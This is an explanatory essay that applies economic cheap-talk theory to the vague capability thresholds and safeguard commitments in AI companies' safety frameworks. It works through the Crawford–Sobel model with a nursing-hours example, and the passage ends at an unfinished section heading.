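# Vague capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks, explained as cheap talk

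## What AI safety frameworks promise and how outsiders read them

An AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI models says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are the best known. The companies that write these documents also run most of the tests and decide when to release the models. A framework is often outsiders' main advance notice of how a company will act once one of its models becomes dangerous.

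Much of that notice is imprecise. Economists have for decades studied cheap talk, which is communication through statements that carry no direct penalty or reward. One result is that an informed party with interests of its own may do best to stay imprecise. No published work appears to apply this theory to AI safety frameworks. Whether it fits them is an open question, and answering it requires knowing something about what the documents contain and who relies on them.

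### The if-then form

AI safety frameworks are built around if-then commitments. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines these as conditional protocols under which a developer responds with specific measures when a model reaches a capability level the developer fixed in advance. This level is the capability threshold, and the safeguard clause is the passage stating what the developer will, may or intends to do once a model reaches it. A developer following its framework tests whether a model reaches the threshold and carries on as before if it doesn't. If it does, the developer adds protection, for instance by training the model to refuse certain requests or by securing its weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run a copy. If adequate protection is not ready, the developer holds the model back or stops developing it.

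OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), classes a model as "High" in biology if it can help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, and if it helps more than the tools available in 2021 did. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has reduced the associated risks far enough. A model is "Critical" if it might enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. For these models, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

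METR, a nonprofit that designs tests for dangerous AI capabilities, compared twelve AI safety frameworks. It found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

Painter (2025), METR's policy director, argues in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that if-then commitments let people who disagree about the speed of AI progress agree on a policy. Someone who thinks dangerous capabilities are far off gives up nothing by accepting the commitment, since on that view the safeguards will never be required, and someone who thinks such capabilities are near gets a plan for them. The argument depends on both people recognising when the condition is met, and a loosely worded threshold makes that harder.

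### From the 2023 policies to the Seoul commitments

Painter traces the idea to early 2023, when METR developed it with advice from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others. Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI (2023) released a beta version of its own in December and called it a "living document". Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), the signatories agreed to assess their models' risks, define thresholds at which those risks would be unacceptable without mitigation, and apply the mitigations. They also agreed to publish a framework covering all this by the Paris summit of February 2025. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed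 twelve published frameworks, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published none, and IBM had only summarised its existing practices, so these seven were about ten months past the deadline.

Developers also rewrite their frameworks, some often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after one of its models neared the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

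Some companies now have a legal compliance document alongside their voluntary safety framework. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices align with new legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also has a compliance document. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a charge by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that this document is weaker than the voluntary policy it supplements.

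### Who reads the frameworks

Legislators and regulators read safety frameworks because laws in California and the European Union now refer to them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They name several other groups that could use such an assessment: investors who want to gauge their exposure, business customers who may inherit the risks of a model they build into their products, and campaigners looking for gaps that legislation could fill.

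Investors became a more direct audience in November 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares. One threshold in Anthropic's voluntary safety policy concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company first told prospective shareholders it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and then, in an amendment filed on 10 November, said it had determined that the threshold had been met. The company made these statements in a prospectus, where securities law punishes false statements.

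Staff read the frameworks too, though most of the evidence on this comes from people with a stake in the matter. Painter says he has seen companies hire more people for security and safety once they have a framework, because managers realise that unfinished safeguards could one day delay the next model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes in an essay how he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. thezvi, who quotes and partly disputes the essay in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that a candidate who wants the job has a motive to name such a practice whether or not it affected the decision, so the rivals may be learning less than they think.

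Rival developers also read the frameworks. In Painter's experience, companies drafting a framework want to know what others have committed to. Several of the developers that Stelling and colleagues examined measure the risk of their own models relative to competitors. But reading a rival's framework does not seem to tell them much about what that rival will do. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI argued for common industry standards in late 2026 partly on the ground that it had paused training, to its competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI was arguing for a policy it wanted, but its professed uncertainty still matters because few readers are better placed to interpret a competitor's framework.

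### Cheap talk and what it is not

Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker, that binds nobody, and that the listener cannot check at the time. It can still be true and useful. If a visitor asks a friend which of two restaurants is better, the visitor cannot check the answer before dinner but does well to follow it, since the friend has no reason to mislead. Problems arise when the informed party (the sender) wants the other party (the receiver) to act differently from how the receiver would act if fully informed. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much a sender in that position can still convey.

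CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal as a statement or action that will hurt the sender politically, financially or in reputation if it backs down. In Michael Spence's 1973 account, which *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* applies to hiring, the burden comes from producing the signal, and it must be heavier for some senders than for others. An employer can learn something from a qualification because able candidates can earn it more easily. Anthropic's decision to put off pre-training its next model, the first large stage of building it, may qualify as a costly signal. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* gives the delay as at least six weeks. A developer that cared little about safety would be less willing to give up those weeks, so the delay is some evidence that Anthropic cares about it. Outsiders cannot easily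 judge how strong that evidence is, because they cannot see what else the company might have needed the time for.

A verifiable disclosure differs from cheap talk because the receiver can check it. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November METR published its finding that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, so readers don't have to take Anthropic's word for that figure. OpenAI proposes basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and has released perplexity figures for its own models. InfoCom reports that these figures come from the company's internal code and that third parties cannot verify them. Readers therefore have to take OpenAI's word for the figures, which makes them cheap talk however exact they are.

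A customer can rely on a binding contract because it can be enforced. A supplier that misses a delivery date owes damages, so the customer doesn't need to guess whether the supplier is trustworthy.

CSET counts public commitments to test AI models among its examples of costly signals, which makes it harder to dismiss safety frameworks as cheap talk. It calls the mechanism tying hands, in which the sender makes a promise before an audience that will punish a retreat. A framework might work this way, because staff could resign, customers could leave, or legislators could lose patience if the developer backed down. But an audience can punish only a retreat that it can recognise, and Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether a developer has kept them. A developer can therefore bring its framework closer to cheap talk by wording its commitments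 vaguely.

For about their first two years, safety frameworks were close to cheap talk, because developers wrote the terms, judged their own compliance and could change the terms without penalty. That is now only partly true. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and the EU's code of practice requires signatories to submit a framework. However, Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation under the California law remains unclear.

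### Free words and imprecise ones

OpenAI's biological threshold depends on whether a model gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and its safeguard clause depends on whether the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. Neither phrase has an obvious boundary. Pistillo relays a critic's complaint that observers could reasonably disagree about a similar phrase in the company's earlier framework, "meaningfully improved assistance". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what sufficient minimisation means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outsider's reading of the same text, found no stated level of assurance in the safeguards sections and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

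If frameworks are cheap talk, a precise sentence carries no more direct penalty for a developer than a vague one. OpenAI could name a test, a score and the number of months it would be prepared to wait. Numbers are evidently possible, since METR notes that xAI and Magic both rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. A cheap-talk explanation therefore has to account for both why developers write vaguely and why anyone believes them. If no reader believed a framework, a developer would gain nothing by choosing between a vague phrase and an exact one. Vagueness makes sense as a strategy only if some readers believe the framework. It may not be a strategy at all, because a developer may simply not know how to measure what it is worried about.

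### What a developer knows about its model and about itself

A developer has private information about its model because it has run the tests and its employees have often used the model before anyone else sees it. That information is incomplete. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says only that the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic has told investors that it did not always notice at once when its model development sped up, and that it might again fail to notice in time. Outsiders can learn some of what a developer knows if it lets them test the model.

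A developer also has private information about its own resolve, which is how much cost or delay it is willing to bear to keep to its safeguards. Amodei (2026) touches on this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* when he writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends on careful training and on seeing what the model is doing, but also on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Two developers could have identical models, test results and frameworks, yet one would delay a release by six months if its safeguards were not ready, while the other would wait only a week. Evaluating the models could not reveal this difference, because it lies in the companies' finances, their boards and their managers' private decisions. The frameworks give little help, since Stelling and colleagues found that most do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto.

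A developer's resolve can depend on what competitors do. Painter describes an escape clause in the early METR proposal that would let a developer keep scaling up its models if it judged that the risk from AI was already intolerably high and that pausing would make matters worse. The developer would have to notify the authorities and call for state intervention. A developer may therefore be unsure how it would act under pressure, though it still has a better idea than its readers do.

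Of the developer's two secrets, resolve is harder for outsiders to learn and matters more in deciding whether to rely on a framework. Outsiders can see it only when keeping to a safeguard requires a large sacrifice. OpenAI gives an example in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), where it says it held back GPT‑6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Legislators, customers and recruits have to act on a framework's wording well before such a case arises.

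Loose wording also lets a developer with little resolve avoid adding safeguards without breaking its commitment, because it can decide that the assistance its model gives is not yet "meaningful". When a developer says that its model has not reached the threshold, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the model is harmless or the developer is reluctant to pay for the safeguards.

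## How a biased sender communicates when talk is free

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender and a receiver whose interests only partly overlap. The sender could be an AI developer and the receiver a reader of its safety framework, but the reasoning is easier to follow in an example with ordinary numbers.

### State, message and action

A hospital ward will need somewhere between 0 and 100 extra nursing hours next week. The ward manager knows the figure. The finance director, who decides how many hours to pay for, knows only that every figure in that range is equally likely. The director wants to pay for exactly what the ward needs. The manager always wants 5 hours more than the ward needs, because a short-staffed shift causes the manager more trouble than an idle nurse does. The director knows about this preference.

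In the model, the figure the manager knows is the state, s, on a scale from 0 to 1, so 40 hours is 0.4. The manager (the sender) sends a message about s, and the director (the receiver) responds with an action, a, which here is the number of hours to pay for. In the standard version, the receiver's loss is (a − s)² and the sender's is (a − s − b)², so doubling a miss quadruples the loss. The sender's bias is b, which is 0.05 for the ward manager. The talk is cheap because the message appears in neither formula.

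In equilibrium, the sender chooses the message that serves it best, given how the receiver reacts to each message. The receiver chooses its best action, given which states lead the sender to send that message. With squared losses, the best action is the average of those states.

The wording of a message is only a convention. Dean (2017) points out in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, that the sender could use the names of football teams as messages. The receiver only needs to know which states lead to which message.

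In cheap talk, neither the sender nor the receiver can commit to anything beforehand. More outcomes become possible if the receiver can commit to a response or the sender can commit to a disclosure policy (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4*, MIT course slides).

### Why full honesty fails

Suppose the manager always reports the true figure and the director always believes it. In a week when the ward needs 40 hours, the manager wants 45 and can get them by reporting 45, so the manager will stop reporting the true figure.

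The director could subtract 5 hours from every report, but then a manager who needs 40 hours and wants 45 would say 50. Giving each level of need its own message doesn't help either, because a manager who needs 40 hours could still send the message for 45.

A biased sender gains from exaggerating only if it can do so in small enough steps. Wolitzky gives an example with four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. In state 0, an honest sender gets the action 0, which is 3/16 below what it wants. If it claims to be in state 1/4, it gets an action only 1/16 above what it wants, so it lies. If the bias were below 1/8, claiming the next state up would lead to an action further from what the sender wants than honesty would, so it would tell the truth. On a continuous scale, the sender can exaggerate by as little as it likes, so any bias rules out full honesty.

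In the four-state example, the sender can still convey some information. Suppose the states are equally likely, and the sender has one message for the lower two and another for the upper two. The receiver would respond with 1/8 and 5/8. A sender in state 1/4 wants 7/16, which is closer to 5/8, so it would send the high message, and that message would no longer mean only the upper two states. An uneven split works, with one message for state 0 and another for the remaining three. The receiver then responds with 0 and 1/2. A sender in state 0 wants 3/16 and prefers 0, while senders in the other three states prefer 1/2. The receiver can believe a claim to be in the lowest state because a sender in any other state would do worse by making it.

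### Why messages cover intervals

On the continuous scale, the sender compares any two actions that the receiver might choose in response to different messages and prefers the one closer to s + b. The sender therefore prefers the lower action when the state is below a certain point and the higher action when it is above that point. This means the states that lead to any one action must form an unbroken interval. In effect, the sender tells the receiver which interval the state is in, but not where in that interval it lies.

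The number of these intervals is limited. At the switching point t, the action the sender wants, t + b, lies halfway between the two neighbouring actions. The lower action is an average of states no higher than t, so it is at least b below the halfway point. The higher action must then be at least b above it. Neighbouring actions are therefore at least 2b apart, so only a limited number fit on a scale from 0 to 1.

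Wolitzky proves the same result for a wider class of preferences. Each party must have a single best action that rises with the state, and the sender's best action must exceed the receiver's by at least some fixed amount.

### Finding the cutoffs

Call the boundaries between intervals t₁, t₂ and so on, with t₀ = 0 at the bottom and tₙ = 1 at the top if there are n intervals. Because every state is equally likely, the receiver's best response to a message is the midpoint of its interval. A sender exactly at a cutoff must be indifferent between the message for the interval below and the message for the interval above. For the cutoff tᵢ this means

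(tᵢ + b) − (tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 = (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2 − (tᵢ + b).

The left side is the distance from the action the sender wants down to the lower action, and the right side is the distance up to the higher one. Rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If two neighbouring intervals had the same length, the point halfway between their midpoints would be the cutoff between them. The halfway point has to be b above the cutoff, because that is what the sender at the cutoff wants. Lengthening the upper interval by 4b raises its midpoint by 2b and the halfway point by b.

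We only need to check the senders at the cutoffs, because if a sender at a cutoff is indifferent between the higher and lower actions, every sender above that cutoff prefers the higher action and every sender below it prefers the lower one.

The lengths must add up to 1. Write N for the number of intervals and x for the length of the first. The others have lengths x + 4b, x + 8b and so on, and the total is

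Nx + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

The first interval needs a positive length, so N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

For the ward manager, with b = 0.05, this quantity is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the manager can use at most three messages that mean different things. The first interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or 0.133, and the others have lengths 0.333 and 0.533, so the cutoffs are 0.133 and 0.467. The director's actions are 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. The manager can report a need below 13 hours, between 13 and 47, or above 47, and the director pays for about 7, 30 or 73 hours respectively.

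Neither party has a reason to depart from this. A manager who needs 46 hours wants 51, and the 30 hours that come with an honest report are slightly closer to that than the 73 that come with a lie. The manager reports honestly which interval the need falls in because a lie would bring far more hours than the manager wants.

### How much gets through

Residual variance, the average squared gap between the state and the receiver's action, measures how much the receiver still doesn't know. With no communication, the director pays for 50 hours every week, and the residual variance is 1/12, or 0.0833. With three messages, it falls to 0.0159. The square root of the residual variance gives the director's typical error, which drops from about 29 hours to about 13.

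On average, the director loses exactly the residual variance, and the manager loses the residual variance plus b². Before the manager learns the ward's need, both therefore prefer more informative messages, whatever the bias. The manager would be better off, on average, if the director could see the ward's needs directly. But on learning a particular week's need, the manager is again tempted to exaggerate it.

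The same formulas give the most informative outcome for other levels of bias.

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Cutoffs | Residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.0159 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.0308 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.0833 |

A more biased sender communicates less precisely. At a bias of 0.25, the condition for two intervals fails and the message conveys nothing. Greater bias can also reduce the information conveyed without reducing the number of messages. Senders with biases of 0.1 and 0.2 can both say "low" or "high", but for the second sender "high" covers nine-tenths of all states, so the receiver learns little from hearing it.

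With N intervals and a bias of b, the residual variance is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. The first term is the variance that would remain if the intervals were equal, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal. At a bias of 0.2, with two messages, the second term is nearly twice the first, so most of the receiver's remaining uncertainty comes from the unequal intervals needed to keep the sender honest, rather than from having only two messages.

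### Why high claims are the coarsest

The 4b rule also makes messages less precise toward the end of the scale that the sender wants to claim. The ward manager wants the director to think that the need is high, so the manager's lowest message narrows the need to a range of 13 hours, while the highest narrows it only to a range of 53 hours.

If the manager had separate messages for a need of 50 to 75 hours and a need of 75 to 100, the director would respond with about 63 and 88. A manager who needed 74 hours and wanted 79 would send the higher message, so the director could not trust that message. Exaggeration is less of a problem at the bottom of the scale, because the next message up leads to far more hours than a manager with a very low need wants.

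The pattern reverses when the sender wants a lower action than the receiver does. In Dean's worked example of this case, each interval is shorter than the one below it by four times the bias. The longest interval is therefore at the bottom, which is again the end the sender wants to claim.

This result is less general than the finding that messages cover intervals, because it depends partly on every state being equally likely. In Wolitzky's four-state example, the low claim can cover the two lowest states and the high claim the two highest if state 1/4 is much more likely than 0 and state 3/4 is much more likely than 1/2. The receiver then responds with actions close to 1/4 and 3/4, and a sender in state 1/4 prefers the lower action.

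The result also assumes that the sender already knows the state. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) studies a sender who must spend resources to learn the state and chooses how much to learn. If such a sender is biased upward, it can be more precise when it recommends larger actions, which is the reverse of the earlier result. The prediction that high claims are the coarsest is therefore most reliable for senders who would have had the information anyway.

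### Conditions that let more through

The limit on the number of intervals depends on the state having a lowest and a highest possible value. In the standard case, each interval must be longer than the last and the scale ends at 1, so only a limited number fit. Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2022), in *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions*, examined states with no lowest or highest value, for a family of distributions that includes the bell curve. They found an equilibrium for every finite number of intervals.

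It also matters that the sender speaks once and that the receiver hears exactly what the sender said. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) adds a chance that a random message replaces the sender's. In the standard case, a small enough amount of this noise can make both parties better off at almost every level of bias. The paper traces the idea to an example by the economist Roger Myerson, in which the sender uses a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two possible states. If it arrives, the receiver knows the state. If it doesn't, the receiver can't tell whether the pigeon got lost or was never sent, and that doubt can make the sender willing to communicate when a reliable messenger would have been useless.

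Conversation can have a similar effect. Blume and colleagues describe a result by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan in which the two parties first hold a meeting. The sender reveals roughly where the state lies, and the two then exchange random messages that decide whether the meeting counts as a success. The sender reveals more only if the meeting succeeds. Because the sender dislikes the risk of the worse outcome, it is willing to reveal more at the start. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) found in *Straight Talk* that extended conversation improves on the standard model for biases between 1/8 and about 0.354. The cut-off at 0.25 applies only to a single direct message, so a ward manager with a bias of 30 hours could convey something to the director over a long exchange, though nothing in one report.

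### The babbling equilibrium

The receiver in the model is free to ignore the sender. If the director ignores every report and always pays for 50 hours, the manager has no reason to prefer one report over another and may as well pick at random. Random reports carry no information, so the director is right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one.

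Babbling is possible even when the two sides want exactly the same thing. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two states, two messages and two actions, in which both players get a payoff of 2 if the action matches the state and nothing otherwise. They could agree on what each message means and always match the action to the state. But if the sender assigns messages to states at random and the receiver interprets them at random, the action matches the state only half the time, and neither player can do better by changing alone. The authors find this outcome implausible, but economists' standard tests for discarding implausible equilibria do not rule it out.

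There may be other equilibria between babbling and the most informative one. The ward manager and the director could settle on two messages, with a cutoff at 40 hours and responses of 20 and 70. The residual variance would be 0.0233, which is higher than with three messages but much lower than with none. Crawford and Sobel proved that an equilibrium exists for every number of intervals from one up to the maximum.

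Crawford and Sobel's original proof contained an error, but their theorem still stands. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found a counterexample to some of the proof's statements and supplied a correct proof. Wolitzky locates the error in the step showing that if an equilibrium with N intervals exists, so does one with N − 1. The worked numbers here do not rely on that step, because in the standard case, if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1 for some N, it is also less than 1 for any smaller N.

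### Which equilibrium to expect

The prediction that more bias makes talk coarser depends on the two parties reaching the most informative equilibrium available. If they might be babbling instead, a vague or empty message is weak evidence of how far apart their interests are.

Crawford and Sobel argued for the most informative equilibrium because both sides do better in it on average. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, consider this a weak reason, because the sender already knows the state when it speaks and in some states would prefer babbling. For example, a ward manager who needs 45 hours wants 50. A director who ignores all reports will pay for exactly 50, but in the equilibrium with three messages the same manager gets 30.

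Under a different test, called "no incentive to separate", an equilibrium passes if the sender in the lowest state would not prefer to prove its state to the receiver, even if it could. The reasoning is that when every sender is trying to look higher than it is, a receiver has little reason to doubt one that admits to being at the very bottom.

In the lowest state, the ward needs no extra hours that week, but the manager would like 5. Admitting that none are needed would bring 0 hours, 5 fewer than the manager wants. The manager gets 50 hours under babbling and 20 with two messages, and in both cases would rather admit the truth because these are so far above 5. With three messages the manager gets about 7 hours, which is less than 2 too many, and prefers not to admit the truth, so only the equilibrium with three messages passes the test.

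In the standard case, an equilibrium fails the test when its first interval is longer than 4b, which happens exactly when the scale has room for one more interval. Chen and colleagues prove that in any version of the model that meets a certain regularity condition, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

Chen and colleagues also support the test without relying on a proof that the sender does not have. They change the game slightly and see which equilibria survive. In one version, there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver believes whatever it hears. In another, the sender faces a small penalty for lying that grows with the size of the lie. As these chances or penalties shrink towards zero, the equilibria that remain all pass the test, provided that senders in higher states never send lower messages. For the version with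 penalties, the receiver must also respond to a higher message with at least as high an action. Most real senders are probably slightly reluctant to lie, so these changes make the model more realistic.

Joseph Farrell had earlier tried to narrow down the equilibria by suggesting that a receiver should believe a new and unexpected message if exactly the senders it describes would gain from having it believed. This rules out babbling where something better is available, but in the standard case with several equilibria it rules out all the others too, because some group of senders, often at the top of the scale, would always gain from announcing themselves.

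Proof changes the outcome much more when it works in the direction of the sender's bias. Suppose the manager could prove that the need was at least as high as claimed, for instance by showing the director the gaps in the rota. A manager who needed 100 hours would prove it and get more hours than any vague claim would bring. The director would then infer that anyone who stayed vague needed less than 100, so a manager who needed 99 would also want to show the rota, and so on down the scale. Chen and colleagues note that every cheap-talk equilibrium unravels in this way, until the receiver learns everything.

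Gordon and colleagues arrived at the most informative equilibrium in a different way. They assumed that both sides agree on which messages are stronger than others and act consistently with that ranking. The players then adjust step by step, each choosing the best response to what the other has just done. Under the same regularity condition, this process always ends at the equilibrium with the most intervals.

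In this version, a sender with an upward bias also inflates its language and ends up using only the strongest messages available. If the ward manager could describe the need with any of ten words, from "negligible" to "desperate", only the last three would remain in use, and the director would understand the weakest of them to mean a need below 13 hours. The director would allow for the inflation, but an outsider who took the words literally would overestimate the need.

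All of these arguments assume that the sender and receiver agree on which messages are stronger. Chen and colleagues show that if the sender can ignore that order, every equilibrium, including babbling, can survive the small chance of honesty and belief in a version of the game with finitely many states and messages. A director who has never learned how this manager uses words might therefore keep paying for 50 hours a week, and the manager would have no reason to write careful reports.

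## Treating a safety framework as a message from a biased sender

We can apply Crawford and Sobel's model to safety frameworks by treating the developer as the sender and the safeguard clause as its message. The state is the developer's resolve, measured by the longest delay it would accept. The receiver is an outsider, such as a business customer deciding how long a delay to plan for.

Suppose every length of delay from 0 to 12 months is equally likely, and each developer wants outsiders to think it would wait 1.2 months longer than it really would. These illustrative figures correspond to a bias of 0.1 (1.2 months out of 12), which allows at most two distinct messages. Developers that would wait less than 3.6 months make a weak promise, and outsiders plan for a delay of 1.8 months. The rest, whether they would wait 4 months or a year, make the same strong promise, and outsiders plan for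 7.8 months.

This account requires that making the promise not in itself help or hurt the developer, and that outsiders act on what they infer from it. The developer must also know its resolve better than outsiders do and want them to overestimate that resolve, but only up to a point. That limit matters most, because a developer that wants to look as safe as possible can't convey anything about its resolve in this model.

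### Capability levels are not the model's intervals

The "High" and "Critical" levels in OpenAI's framework classify AI models by capability, so they are different from the intervals in the cheap-talk model, which group developers by resolve. A patient developer and an impatient one could both use the same two levels, and adding a third would not help outsiders judge how long either would wait.

A reader could see the intervals only by comparing different developers' safeguard clauses. Amazon's framework, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises it, rules out public deployment of a model that has met a threshold "without appropriate risk mitigation measures". A company willing to spend a year on those measures could publish that sentence, and so could one that would accept as appropriate whatever measures it had after two weeks. The cheap-talk model predicts that developers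 with different levels of resolve will issue the same statement.

Similar wording is still weak evidence for the model. Developers read one another's frameworks and may copy them, and in a babbling equilibrium the wording is unrelated to resolve.

When a developer later announces that one of its models has reached "High", it sends a separate message about the model's capability. An analysis of those announcements would need to define the developer's bias separately. That bias might be in the opposite direction, since a developer may want outsiders to think its model is less dangerous than it is.

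### What developers know and what they want outsiders to believe

The first premise is fairly safe to assume, because a developer's resolve depends on finances and private decisions that outsiders can't see. The developer also can't easily solve this by disclosing more. Brundage points out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that disclosing the information needed to show that a developer is no danger to others may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property.

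Companies that make the same promise seem to differ in how they keep it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored companies on eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The scores depend on what each company has disclosed, so a low score may partly reflect limited disclosure. Because the companies signed up to common commitments instead of each choosing its own words, the study is a poor test of how a developer picks its message. But it does show that outsiders would have been wrong to expect similar conduct from companies that had promised the same things.

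Developers have several reasons to want outsiders to overestimate their resolve. Brundage notes that they want to be trusted, and that competitors cut more corners when they doubt each other's precautions. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model of an AI race in which firms can sometimes benefit from credible commitments to slower, safer development. A firm would do better still if it could get this benefit without slowing down, so it has a reason to exaggerate its commitment.

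### Whether a developer can look too resolute

Suppose every developer wants to look as patient as possible. If one promise led outsiders to plan for a longer delay than another, every developer would make that promise, including those that don't intend to wait. Smith uses this argument in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9 Cheap Talk* to prove that a sender who always wants a higher action cannot change the receiver's action. Such a sender can reveal only facts that don't affect that action. For instance, the most and least patient developers could use one phrase and those in the middle another, but outsiders would plan for six months either way.

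To solve this, the reputation a developer wants has to rise with its actual resolve. An upper limit on that reputation isn't enough, because if every developer wanted outsiders to expect a delay of exactly eight months, a patient developer would have no more reason than an impatient one to choose any particular promise.

Staff could have this effect. Suppose people join a developer because they expect it to hold a model back for eight months if necessary, but it gives in after two weeks. Some may resign, and more are likely to leave the further the developer falls short. A developer that would really wait seven months loses little if recruits expect eight, but one that would wait two weeks might prefer recruits who expect less.

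Investors could have a similar effect, because they and legislators want to hear different things. Smith describes a 1994 model by Gigler in which a firm is about to sell shares and also faces a competitor. News of strong demand raises the share price, but it also leads the competitor to produce more. The firm can't credibly tell either of them anything in private, because it would always tell investors that demand was strong and the competitor that it was weak. But if it makes one public statement to both, it can credibly report a range for demand. This works because a firm with stronger demand cares more about keeping a larger share of its profits than about holding back its competitor. The amount it has to raise must also be neither too small nor too large.

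A safety framework is a public statement too. A promise of great patience may reassure legislators but worry investors, who expect months of lost revenue. A developer that would in fact pause will disappoint impatient investors eventually, so it may not mind worrying them now. A developer that wouldn't pause has more to lose if investors mark down its shares for delays that will never happen. If that difference is large enough compared with what each gains from legislators' trust, the two kinds of developer will prefer different reputations.

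This is the best case for the third premise, but it is only a possibility. No one appears to have measured how the reputation a developer wants varies with its resolve, and the relationship probably depends on who reads the framework. Recruits and investors may give a hasty developer some reason to be modest, but legislators alone give it very little.

### When a broken promise makes talk costly

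A promise can be cheap talk even if the developer could lose staff or investors by breaking it. In the model, talk is cheap as long as the words affect the sender only through what the receiver does in response. A recruit who resigns in disappointment does so because she had believed the developer was more patient than it was. The developer's loss therefore depends on her expectation and its actual resolve, and the model allows for both.

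A journalist can print a developer's promise next to an account of how the developer broke it, and this will embarrass the developer even if no one ever believed the promise. The promise is then no longer cheap talk, and a developer that expects to break it will face more embarrassment for a strong promise than for a weak one.

It's often hard to tell these two kinds of cost apart. Smith considers a manager who wants a high share price, but not too high, because investors might later discover the exaggeration and stop believing the manager. He finds this explanation reasonable, but thinks the risk looks more like a cost attached to the message, and that economists would ideally model the loss of credibility directly. His objection applies to much of what might restrain an AI developer.

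A reader commenting on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter lists several ways that abandoning a voluntary commitment could hurt a developer, including making it look hypocritical to employees and regulators and possibly exposing it to liability for deceptive advertising or misleading shareholders. The reader doesn't estimate how large these harms are. If they are small, the cheap-talk model may still be a good approximation. If they are large, a strong promise can be informative for the same reason as a costly signal, and a developer has a separate motive to choose words that no one can hold against it.

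The fourth premise is therefore in some tension with the third. The easiest explanation for why a hasty developer would avoid a strong promise is that breaking it would hurt the developer, but this can also mean that the promise wasn't cheap talk. The cheap-talk explanation needs the harm to come from someone believing the developer and acting on that belief.

### What outsiders do with the promise

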